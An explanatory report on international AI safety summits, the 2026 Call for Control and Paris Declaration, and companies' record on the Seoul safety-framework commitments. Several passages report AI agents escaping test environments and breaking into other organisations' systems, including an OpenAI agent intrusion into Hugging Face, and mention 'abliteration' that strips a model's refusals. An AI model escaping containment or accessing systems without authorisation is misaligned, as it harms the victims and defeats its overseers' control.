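# International AI safety conferences and cross-border transparency

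## What are the international AI safety conferences, and what are they for?

International AI safety conferences are meetings where governments, usually with AI companies and researchers, discuss the dangers of the most capable AI systems and how to address them together. The best known are a series of government-hosted summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, moved to Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and continues in Geneva in June 2027. Alongside the summits, governments and companies have developed practices of cross-border transparency, in which companies or states disclose information that reaches governments, evaluators or the public in other countries.

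### Why governments meet about frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Very few countries build them. As a rough measure, the United States has about 75% of the computing capacity in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, according to United Nations scientific panel figures reported in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). But people use the models nearly everywhere, and an attacker or a malfunctioning system in one country can do damage in another. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Government of the Netherlands, a group of governments and companies conclude from this that no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks alone.

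Knowledge, like computing power, is unevenly spread. In November 2026, Gerhard Andrey, a member of the Swiss parliament, complained in Inside IT's political column *Parldigi direkt* that developers still largely test their own models. Participants in a closed policy dialogue summarised by Tanner and colleagues said that outsiders see little of how frontier companies manage risk internally beyond model cards and safety frameworks. A model card is a developer's description of a model's abilities and test results. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It usually contains risk thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or stop.

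Countries that use frontier models without building them also worry about losing access to them. In July 2026, researchers told British MPs that the UK could not count on continued access to the most advanced systems (Oxford Martin School, *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*, 2026). A government in that position depends on foreign companies for the technology and for most of what it knows about the technology's dangers.

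### The summit series

| Summit and date | Host | Who attended | Main output | Next host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Senior officials, including China's; company executives, researchers, civil society | Bletchley Declaration (28 countries and the EU); first AI safety institutes; an international scientific report | South Korea, with the UK |
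| AI Seoul Summit, 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea and the UK | The same governments, with China at the ministerial meeting only; selected companies | Seoul Declaration; Seoul commitments by 16 companies; plan for a network of institutes | France |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | France | National leaders, heads of international organisations, companies, academics, NGOs | Statement with 61 countries' signatures, but not those of the US and UK | India |
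| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, 16–20 February 2026 | India | Heads of state and ministers, among them the leaders of India, Brazil and Switzerland | New Delhi Declaration | Switzerland |
| Geneva AI Summit, 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland | Expected: governments, international organisations, companies, researchers, civil society | Planned: partnerships, projects and joint roadmaps | United Arab Emirates (2028) |

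The New Delhi dates cover the whole event week, as listed in Digital Watch's *2027 Geneva AI Summit*. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, had listed the summit itself for 19–20 February. Switzerland's president confirmed Geneva as the next venue in a visit to New Delhi and named the United Arab Emirates as host for 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

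*The AI Seoul Summit*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS, records that participants at Bletchley planned to meet every six months. They kept to that schedule only once, between Bletchley and Seoul, and the gaps have since grown while models have improved faster. Nearly nine months passed between Seoul and Paris, a year passed between Paris and New Delhi, and sixteen months will pass between New Delhi and Geneva.

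Of the first three summit declarations, only Bletchley's has both American and Chinese signatures. China attended the Seoul summit but did not sign the Seoul Declaration. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* (2024) calls the reason unclear but suggests that Beijing may have disliked rules it saw as Western. In Paris, China signed but the United States and Britain did not, as the Czech news site Aktuálně.cz reported in *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*.

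The subject matter has widened too. Bletchley dealt almost entirely with frontier AI, which some people disliked from the start. Expert reactions published by the University of Oxford (2023) included a complaint that the organisers had defined safety so narrowly that they ignored research on the harms of existing systems. The Seoul hosts added "innovation" and "inclusivity" to the agenda. In Paris, safety was one of several topics, and *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, describes a turn to boosterism.

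In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a memo for officials planning the summits, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) concede that a broad agenda attracts more countries and that a narrow one can look preoccupied with the negative. But they worry that a broad agenda also brings in a much larger group of technology companies and draws the talks into older disputes, such as those over social media. They propose two tracks: one on advanced AI for a core group of states and leading developers, and one on public benefits for anyone the host invites. Eighteen months later, in *The Future of the AI Summit Series: One Year Later*, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) found that participation had grown, but that each host still set the agenda and the secretariat was still ad hoc. They argued again for two tracks.

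The Geneva summit also looks likely to have a broad agenda. The Swiss government's two priorities for it are AI as a driver of prosperity and the trustworthy and safe use of AI, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). IANS's *India, Switzerland look at closer ties on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that an official preparatory event in Bengaluru identified AI for science, data-sharing, access to computing and the energy use of data centres as fields for cooperation. Andrey instead wants the summit to provide an international basis for handling extreme risks, like those that exist for nuclear power and large banks.

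The Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026 is not part of the series, and it is a different document from the statement from the Paris summit of February 2025. It came out of a remote meeting that President Macron of France called. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that six governments and ten companies backed it, but the American and Chinese governments did not.

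### Other forums

Several other bodies hold meetings on the same problems. The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, runs a reporting scheme for AI developers called the Hiroshima AI Process, and its leaders had lunch with the heads of AI companies at their summit in Évian in June 2026. Britain intends to make AI a leading priority of its 2027 presidency of the G20, the wider group of major economies, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The UN opened a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, which drew delegates from more than 170 countries, according to *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026) from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. China hosts the yearly World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed an agreement there in July 2026 to set up a World AI Cooperation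 Organization. Scientists also meet without governments, for instance in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which have brought senior Chinese and Western researchers together since 2023.

In January 2025, Velasco and colleagues could defend the summit series as the only forum that concentrated on the most capable AI systems. That defence is weaker now because the UN dialogue made safe and trustworthy AI one of its four themes, the G7 discussed incident sharing at Évian, and the summits themselves have moved away from that focus.

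### Four jobs a conference can do

A conference can get governments to agree on the facts, extract promises, set up technical work that continues after the delegates leave, and open channels for warnings. Delegates cannot test a model or inspect a company in two days of talks. A meeting may do well at one of the four aims and fail at the rest, so it makes sense to judge its success at each separately.

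**Agreeing on the facts.** The Bletchley summit launched an expert report on the science of frontier AI, and an interim version came out in time for the Seoul summit. Brookings compares this with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose experts assess the evidence for all governments, but notes that AI changes far faster than the climate. The UN has since formed its own 40-member scientific panel, whose co-chairs refused to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. These efforts will succeed if governments with opposed policies rely on the same account of what the models can do, and have it before they must decide. There is some sign of this in Chinese AI law, which now includes the risk categories of the international reports, according to participants in the dialogue that Tanner and colleagues describe.

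One purpose of the summits is to extract promises from companies. In Seoul, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, agreed to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit nine months later. Velasco and colleagues credit the regular schedule of meetings and the involvement of heads of state, which they think made company managers take safety more seriously. If they are right, the Geneva summit will lose some of this influence, because the Swiss, to save money, will not hold a meeting of heads of state and government there, according to the Swiss newspaper Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027*. A promise succeeds when it names an act and a date, when outsiders can tell whether the act took place, and when the company performs it even at some disadvantage to itself. Someone must also keep track of the promises, and no permanent secretariat exists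 to do so. In *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI undertakes to track what participants agreed at each summit.

**Setting up technical work.** An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models (some have since dropped "safety" from their names). Britain and the United States announced the first two around the Bletchley summit. By the end of the Seoul summit, Japan, South Korea and Canada had announced theirs, and ten countries and the EU had declared that their institutes would cooperate. This led to what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Much of the institutes' value comes from testing models before public release (pre-deployment testing), because a government can still ask for changes then. A better sign of success than the number of institutes would be that two of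 them can test the same model, get comparable results, and keep doing so after an election or a change of host. Brookings adds that the institutes need to agree on what level of risk is too high and how to test for it, which they had not done in 2024.

**Opening channels for warnings.** A serious incident is an event in which an AI system caused, or nearly caused, grave harm, though legal definitions differ. If one happens in a Californian data centre, a ministry in Nairobi or Oslo may need to know within hours. This requires a contact on each side who answers, and a shared understanding of what to report. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* reports that the Paris Declaration's signatories favour "early warning systems" for such events. A channel works if warnings reach someone with the power to act while action still helps, and governments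 can rehearse this before a disaster. Agreeing on definitions may be harder, since even New York and California, two states under one federal government, have had to coordinate on what counts as an AI incident.

These jobs call for different participants. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* says that universal membership gives decisions more weight but makes agreement harder, while a small group can act but will look exclusive. It suggests a core group of the EU and 15 countries, including China, India and the United Arab Emirates. A group of that size seems sensible for promises and technical work, since only a few governments have authority over a frontier developer or the staff to test its models. It is less suited to warnings, because a country outside the group would still suffer the effects of an incident and would hear about it late.

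### Declarations, commitments, standards and treaties

Conferences produce several kinds of document, which news reports often confuse. A *declaration* is a joint political statement of what the signatories believe and intend. If they break it, they lose some reputation but face no other penalty. A *voluntary commitment* is a promise by a company or a state to do particular things. It also carries no legal penalty, but it is specific enough that others can later check whether it was kept. A *standard* is a technical specification adopted by an expert body, for example on how to test a system or manage its risks. Nobody has to follow a standard until a law or a contract refers to it. In 2026, European standards bodies approved the first document from their joint AI committee, as part of implementing the EU's AI Act.

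Under international law, a *treaty* binds the states that ratify it, and it applies to companies through the laws those states then pass. Velasco and colleagues give the example of the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which governments stopped the production and import of substances that destroy the ozone layer. They attribute part of its success to its clearly defined scope. The AI summits have produced no treaty.

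Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the content of the Paris Declaration but that without regulators to follow up "it will never work". The usual reply is that voluntary texts prepare the way for law, though this depends on a legislature willing to pass one. In the EU, the code of practice for general-purpose AI built on commitments from the summits, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. In the United States, where most frontier developers are, the June 2026 executive order on advanced AI expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The same company promise can therefore become a legal duty in Europe and remain voluntary in the United States.

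### To the public, to one's own government, to foreign governments

Disclosure also differs by who receives it. Information that a developer publishes is available in every country at once, including to criminals and competitors, so a prudent developer leaves out details of how to misuse a model and anything it considers a trade secret. For this reason, participants in the July 2026 dialogue suggested that governments separate what companies must tell the public from what they should tell only institutions and evaluators.

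A developer can tell its own government more, under secrecy laws and with some trust on both sides. The American executive order lets developers give federal agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before release. The scheme is voluntary, and Tanner and colleagues point out that the order does not say what the agencies are to evaluate. Other countries learn what the agencies find only if the US government shares it.

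Disclosure to foreign governments is the rarest kind and the one that countries without frontier developers most need. A company can disclose directly to a foreign institute, or one state can disclose to another. Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argued in Seoul for an international reporting regime covering AI developers and the firms that supply their computing power. One of his reasons, according to the Initiative's *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits* (2024), is that such a regime would expose attempts to escape domestic regulation, because a developer that moved its work abroad would still appear in the reports. The obstacle is that a rival state may use the disclosures to catch up, or may not believe them. Belief depends on verification, which means that someone else checks whether a disclosure is true or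 a promise has been kept.

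## What have governments agreed at these meetings?

Between November 2023 and November 2026, governments issued seven main joint texts on AI and its risks. Five came from the summit series. The leaders of Finland and Norway launched another, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, in September 2026, and the Paris Declaration followed in November. None is legally binding, so their effect depends largely on how precisely the signatories worded their promises and whether anyone else can check them.

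| Text | Risks named | Who should do what | By when | Could an outsider tell if it was done? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November 2023 | Catastrophic harm from frontier models, through misuse or loss of control; cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation in particular | Governments: build a shared scientific understanding and risk-based policies. Developers: be more open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities | A further meeting in 2024 | The meeting, yes; the rest is too general |
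| Seoul Declaration, 21 May 2024 | A broad range, none singled out | Governments: make their rules compatible; create or expand safety institutes and have them cooperate | No date | Yes, for the institutes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | Help with chemical or biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | Governments: work out with companies and researchers at what point risks become severe | Proposals before the Paris summit of February 2025 | Yes |
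| Paris statement, 11 February 2025 | Digital divides, concentrated markets, effects on work and the environment | Governments: promote accessible, trustworthy and sustainable AI | No date | Hardly |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Unequal access, energy demand, insecure systems | Governments: cooperate under seven headings, through voluntary platforms | No date | Only whether the platforms exist |
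| Call for Control, 21 September 2026 | AI systems that get round test safeguards and break into real-world systems | Companies: mandatory testing and independent evaluation. Governments: common standards and shared incident reports. UN members: explore a new institution | No date | Partly, since laws and institutions are public |
| Paris Declaration, 9 November 2026 | Cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse; misaligned models and loss of control | Developers: disclose risks, support outside evaluation, be able to shut models down. Governments: protect whistleblowers. Both: publish test findings and share warnings | No date | For disclosures and published findings, yes; for shutdown mechanisms, no |

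The most specific promise in the table was made in Seoul, where ministers from 27 countries and the EU undertook to work out at what point the risk from a frontier model becomes severe, and to develop proposals before the Paris summit. The 2025 Paris statement contained no such thresholds. In the Call, leaders want an institution that would bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed", but they do not specify any thresholds. The Paris Declaration has no shared risk limits either, as the journalist Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. Two and a half years after Seoul, governments still have not agreed how dangerous a model must be before someone has to act. They made more progress on the institutes, probably because each government could set up its own without waiting for the others.

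### From "safety" to "action" to "impact"

The texts changed along with the names of the summits. At Bletchley, governments wrote of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The first priority in the 2025 Paris statement is access to AI, to narrow the digital divide, and "safe" appears in a list of adjectives with "open", "inclusive", "transparent" and "ethical". The French version, posted by the Gendarmerie nationale, limits the statement to civilian uses, in line with the earlier summits. The signatories asked for a "global dialogue" on AI governance and wanted to avoid "market concentration", according to Agence Europe's *AI Summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*.

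Press counts of the Paris signatories differ. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) gives 58 countries and Aktuálně.cz gives 61. These counts may have been taken hours apart, as the French presidency expected more countries to sign after the event. Agence Europe's figure of around a hundred may be the number of countries that attended.

Judging by their stated reasons, the United States seems to have stayed out because it feared too much regulation, and Britain because it found too little in the statement about security. Vice-President J. D. Vance told the delegates that AI would not bring a new industrial revolution if governments stopped developers from taking risks. He offered partnership to everyone present, Aktuálně.cz reports, but he wanted rules that help the technology develop and objected to what he saw as ideological interference with it. The British government said it only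 joins initiatives "in the UK's national interest", as Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters. A British spokesperson also said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security.

A year later, the United States signed the New Delhi Declaration. CADE Project's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) lists its seven "chakras", or pillars, as skills, access for social empowerment, trustworthy systems, energy efficiency, science, shared AI resources, and economic growth and social good. Most of them come with a voluntary platform, charter or set of principles. Under the pillar on trust, for instance, governments took note of a Trusted AI Commons, a place to share technical resources and good practice. None of the pillars is specifically about frontier models, and the signatories describe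 the whole declaration as voluntary and non-binding.

The CADE Project counts 91 endorsers of the New Delhi text, including international organisations such as the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (12 March 2026) says the United States joined 91 countries and organisations, which would make 92. Other counts are as low as 86. China and all the G7 members endorsed the text, so it has both American and Chinese signatures, as Bletchley's does.

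At the same summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, repeated that the United States "totally reject[s]" global governance of AI. That position is consistent with signing the declaration if "governance" means binding rules or new international bodies, since the declaration creates neither and notes respect for national sovereignty. Kratsios also said that regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks are necessary. Brookings infers that Washington may be open to voluntary cooperation. That inference seems weaker now than it did in March, because in November the American government took part in the Paris meeting but did not sign another voluntary text.

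The agenda moved because the hosts had interests of their own. The weekend before the 2025 Paris summit, Macron announced plans for €109 billion of AI investment in France, and at the summit Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a €200 billion investment initiative for the EU. Neither had much reason to focus the programme on catastrophic risks. India admitted 300,000 people to its summit and presented its own AI strategy to them, and Brookings found the result closer to a trade show than a policy conference. But a host's interests can change quickly. Macron, who presided over the Paris summit, called the meeting on AI dangers 21 months later.

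The agenda had begun to widen at Seoul in May 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and France had chosen the word "action" for its summit before the American election, so the change of US administration in January 2025 cannot explain how the shift began. It does explain why the US refused to sign in Paris, and the new administration's dislike of regulation has affected what later hosts could hope to get signed.

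The wish to include more countries fits the timing of the change better. According to Brookings, the change happened because much of the world wants to share in AI and fears being excluded by cost, regulation or systems that do not suit local needs. India presented itself as the first host from the Global South (broadly, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) and as a bridge to the rest of the world. The number of endorsers tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi. The wish for wider inclusion seems to best explain the general direction, while the hosts' interests seem to explain what each summit focused on instead of safety.

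There is a good case for the broader agenda. A government with no frontier developer and few computing resources gets little from a meeting about the internal tests of companies in California. It has more reason to attend, and to send someone senior, if the programme includes models in its own languages or help with public services. Safety was still on the programme in New Delhi, where the scientist Yoshua Bengio presented the new International AI Safety Report and a panel discussed a second version of the G7's reporting scheme for developers. Wider access can itself be a safety measure if it helps more countries evaluate models themselves.

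Critics of the broader agenda complain that signing its declarations commits governments to too little. A government can endorse all seven pillars of the New Delhi Declaration without changing a law or asking developers for anything, and much the same is true of the 2025 Paris statement. Bletchley also weakens the argument that only a broad and harmless text can bring the United States and China together, since both signed a declaration there that was largely about catastrophic risk, although the United States had a different government in 2023. The complaint seems right about the texts but less so about the subject matter. The drafters could have covered access and dangerous capabilities in the same document, as the leaders of Finland and Norway did seven months after New Delhi.

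### The return of safety in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' computer systems. These incidents explain much of the urgency that autumn, but they did not start the renewed attention to safety. G7 leaders had lunch with AI executives at Évian on 17 June, before the best-known break-in. In that attack, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes the November meeting in Paris as a continuation of the Évian contacts.

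The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which opened in Geneva in July 2026, originated in the Global Digital Compact that UN members agreed to in 2024. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Dialogue and the UN's scientific panel in the same resolution, restricted both to non-military uses of AI, and scheduled the Dialogue's first two sessions for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The Dialogue is the only one of these forums that every UN member can attend without an invitation. The General Assembly designed the first session to end in a summary by the co-chairs rather than a negotiated declaration, so delegates could discuss safe and trustworthy AI without having to agree on anything. This may be useful for governments that first hear about frontier risks there, but the Dialogue has so far produced no promises to include in the table above.

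On 21 September, during the UN General Assembly's high-level week in New York, the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call for Control. Støre told the newspaper VG that they were responding to concerns from people in AI companies about increasingly capable systems, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Two days later, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council at a meeting on AI, the Associated Press reported. The Paris signatories later cited the Évian talks, the Council meeting and the Call as groundwork for their own declaration, but did not mention New Delhi.

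*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) is less than a page long. It refers to AI systems that have recently circumvented testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. The leaders ask companies for transparent safety protocols, including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation, with enough access for evaluators to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution for standards and verification, which Støre compared to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

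On 21 September the Finnish presidency listed 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. The next day Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were all missing. Elbalad News' *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة.. إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* noted that the Call contains no explanation for the American and Chinese absence. Britain's absence seems unlikely to reflect hostility, because Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the same week that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during his country's G20 presidency.

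Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the Call is not binding, creates no UN agency or global testing regime, and leaves the thresholds for governments to negotiate. UN Secretary-General António Guterres nevertheless welcomed it.

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, thinks the leaders have misunderstood the problem: society is losing control of the companies rather than the technology, and the companies can carry on undisturbed during the years it would take to reach a global agreement. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he wants the EU and the United States to enforce the laws they already have, including those against hacking, and to threaten executives with prison and their companies with fines in the billions. He is right that hacking is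 already a crime in most places and that prosecutors can act without a summit. But his plan depends heavily on an American government that has shown little interest in regulating these companies, and it leaves countries outside the EU and the United States hoping that others will enforce the law.

In an open letter on 13 October, around 400 scientists from 34 countries went further than the Call. They argued that voluntary industry commitments are not enough, and asked for an international body to oversee containment standards and keep a registry of significant security incidents. Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026) reports that they also wanted developers to keep frontier models disconnected from external networks at first. A few days before the letter, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had told Reuters that the AI Act was sufficient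 to deal with rogue AI systems, although the Commission's president had signed the Call three weeks earlier.

### The Paris Declaration

About fifty people took part in Macron's meeting on 9 November, in person or by video. They included eight foreign heads of state or government, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and representatives of the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The Élysée published the resulting text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch government published it as the Paris Declaration.

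The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the signatories as of 9 November: six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups. On 10 November the Government of the Netherlands listed nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Dutch page omits the Japanese company Sakana AI without explanation and names no civil society groups. The signatories include both OpenAI, which owned the attacker in July's break-in, and Hugging Face, which was the victim. Google, Meta, xAI and all Chinese developers are absent. The declaration remains open to others, but no further signatories appear to have joined by mid-November.

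In the French and Dutch versions, the participants call for urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian version, which has the shorter list of governments, omits "verification". The extra word changes little in practice, because no version includes a promise to let others verify anything in particular.

The first of the three main commitments concerns evaluation. Governments, researchers and developers will establish a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, especially misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that escape human control. They will publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and create a shared public repository. This is one of the more useful promises in the declaration because researchers in any country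 could use the repository and anyone could check whether it had been created. But the signatories have not said who will run it, who will fund it, or who will decide which findings are sensitive.

In the second commitment, on responsibility, developers promise to disclose the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their models, and to have mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". The last phrase matters because the summer's incidents involved models under test, well before any harm to a customer. The shutdown promise covers only models within the developers' control, and nobody can recall an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may download, once copies are in circulation. The signatories acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", in which a user alters a downloaded model to remove its trained refusals, but they promise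 no measure against it.

The promise on outside testing contains the most hedges. Developers will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that admits no outside evaluators today could continue that practice and claim to have complied. The signatories also promise to comply strictly with safety standards, but only those that national authorities have set or recognised, so this promise has no effect in countries without such standards.

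Governments worded their own commitments weakly. In the published text, policymakers only "recognize the need" for laws clarifying who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders, although ABC Color reports that they committed themselves to clarifying this. Their firmest commitment is to offer secure and confidential channels for whistleblowers, including company employees, who want to report systemic risks. Nine governments could each set up these channels without waiting for a treaty or for the US government, and anyone can check whether each country has done so.

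The third commitment covers information sharing, incident reports and early warnings. The signatories want to align how they classify incidents and to share timely information about serious ones, between companies as well as between states. Three years after Bletchley, work on a new mechanism for this is still at an early stage. The signatories agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

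The Paris text covers developers in much more detail than the Call but requires less of them. It replaces mandatory pre-deployment testing with support for evaluation where appropriate, and it drops the proposed UN institution. Governments probably gave up these points to get company signatures, which the Call never had. Sixteen companies had already made commitments in Seoul, although the French presidency presents the declaration as the first to bring together company commitments to a coordinated international response. It does seem to be the first time that heads of government and chief executives have signed one document that gives duties to both.

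Only five countries, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, signed both the Call and the Paris Declaration. The other fifteen on the Finnish list, including Germany, Spain and Singapore, are missing from the Dutch one. All eight foreign heads of state or government whom ABC Color lists at the meeting had signed by the next day, so the gaps in the Dutch list may have more to do with who attended than with who agrees.

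CeSIA, a French AI safety group, immediately objected that the text lacks enforcement, according to Stanciuc. Libnanews reported that the French presidency's communiqué contained no timetable or sanctions, and Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Macron was more pleased, claiming in the post translated in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026) that he had secured commitments "from everyone". However, that cannot include the American Treasury Secretary, whose government did not sign.

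A separate text from the same week shows that governments can word a testing rule more firmly. At the Paris Peace Forum, dozens of countries signed the Children First Declaration. UA.News' *UAE and dozens sign AI safety declaration for children* reports Macron's description of it, that no AI system should reach children without prior testing, assessment and authorisation. The signatories included Germany, Spain, South Africa and Australia, which had signed the Call but not the Paris Declaration. The signatories gave themselves until 2045 to achieve concrete results.

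The United States still signs international declarations. On 15 November it signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) describes an agreement to protect sensitive technologies and infrastructure for advanced AI and to reduce excessive dependence on particular suppliers, with working groups to follow. Britain and Japan signed in both Paris and San Francisco. In September, Google, Meta and xAI made voluntary safety promises to the White House in an accord that Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia also signed. The American government and these three companies evidently accept some voluntary texts. They may be absent from the Paris list because they would rather not answer to foreign governments for how American companies test their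 models, though neither Washington nor the companies have confirmed this.

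## Have AI companies kept the promises they made at Seoul?

All twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, and twelve have published one. Several of the twelve have since weakened theirs. Four of the largest developers have retreated from the most demanding promise, which was to stop if they could not make a model safe enough.

### What the companies signed

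The commitments consist of a preamble and eight clauses, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in full.

| Clause | What the companies promised | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| I | Assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training | Only from what the company publishes about its tests |
| II | Set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain them, and monitor whether a model has crossed them | That thresholds exist, yes; a breach, only if they are measurable |
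| III | Explain how they will choose and apply safeguards, including security for unreleased models | The explanation, yes; the safeguards themselves, rarely |
| IV | Set out what they will do if a model crosses a threshold; continue only if the remaining risk stays below it; otherwise do not develop or deploy the model | The written procedure, yes; the decision, hardly |
| V | Keep investing in their ability to do all this | No |
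| VI | Follow clauses I to V, and assign roles and resources | Named roles, yes; actual practice, no |
| VII | Publish how they carry out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal trade secrets out of proportion to the benefit; tell their home governments more | Publications, yes; private reports, no |
| VIII | Explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risks and compliance | Yes |

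Outsiders can most easily check what a company has published. Anyone can see whether it has a framework, whether the framework contains thresholds, and what role it gives outside evaluators. Clause VIII requires very little, since a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

Clause IV matters most and is much harder to check. The company chooses the threshold, measures the risk, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outsiders see the release of a model but seldom the assessment behind it. If a company shelved a model because of clause IV, outsiders would know only if the company announced it or an employee leaked it. The signatories agreed that outsiders or insiders "should" be able to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, but did not specify who would do this.

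The preamble also has a loophole, because the companies' approaches to the commitments "may evolve" as long as they publish the changes and their reasons.

### Who published a framework

Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024. On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, the British government added four more to the official list, bringing the total to twenty. MLex (2025) identified the four as NVIDIA, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI.

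METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks which companies have published safety frameworks. Around the time of the Paris summit, its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed eleven, ten from the original sixteen signatories and one from Magic. xAI's was still marked as a draft. NVIDIA had published one by March, bringing the total to twelve (METR, 2025), and the total was unchanged in December 2025. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still urged Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) to publish one.

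Counts of the companies that have not published the framework they promised range from six to eight. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the risk-management non-profit SaferAI, names six: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight. The other two are evidently IBM and Samsung, which METR lists separately because IBM only summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Eight seems fairer, because the companies had promised a framework "focused on severe risks".

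None of the three Chinese signatories has published a framework, and neither have five others from the United States, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. When the commitments were announced, Inflection's co-founder Reid Hoffman said he looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" in Paris, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Inflection still had not published one in December 2025.

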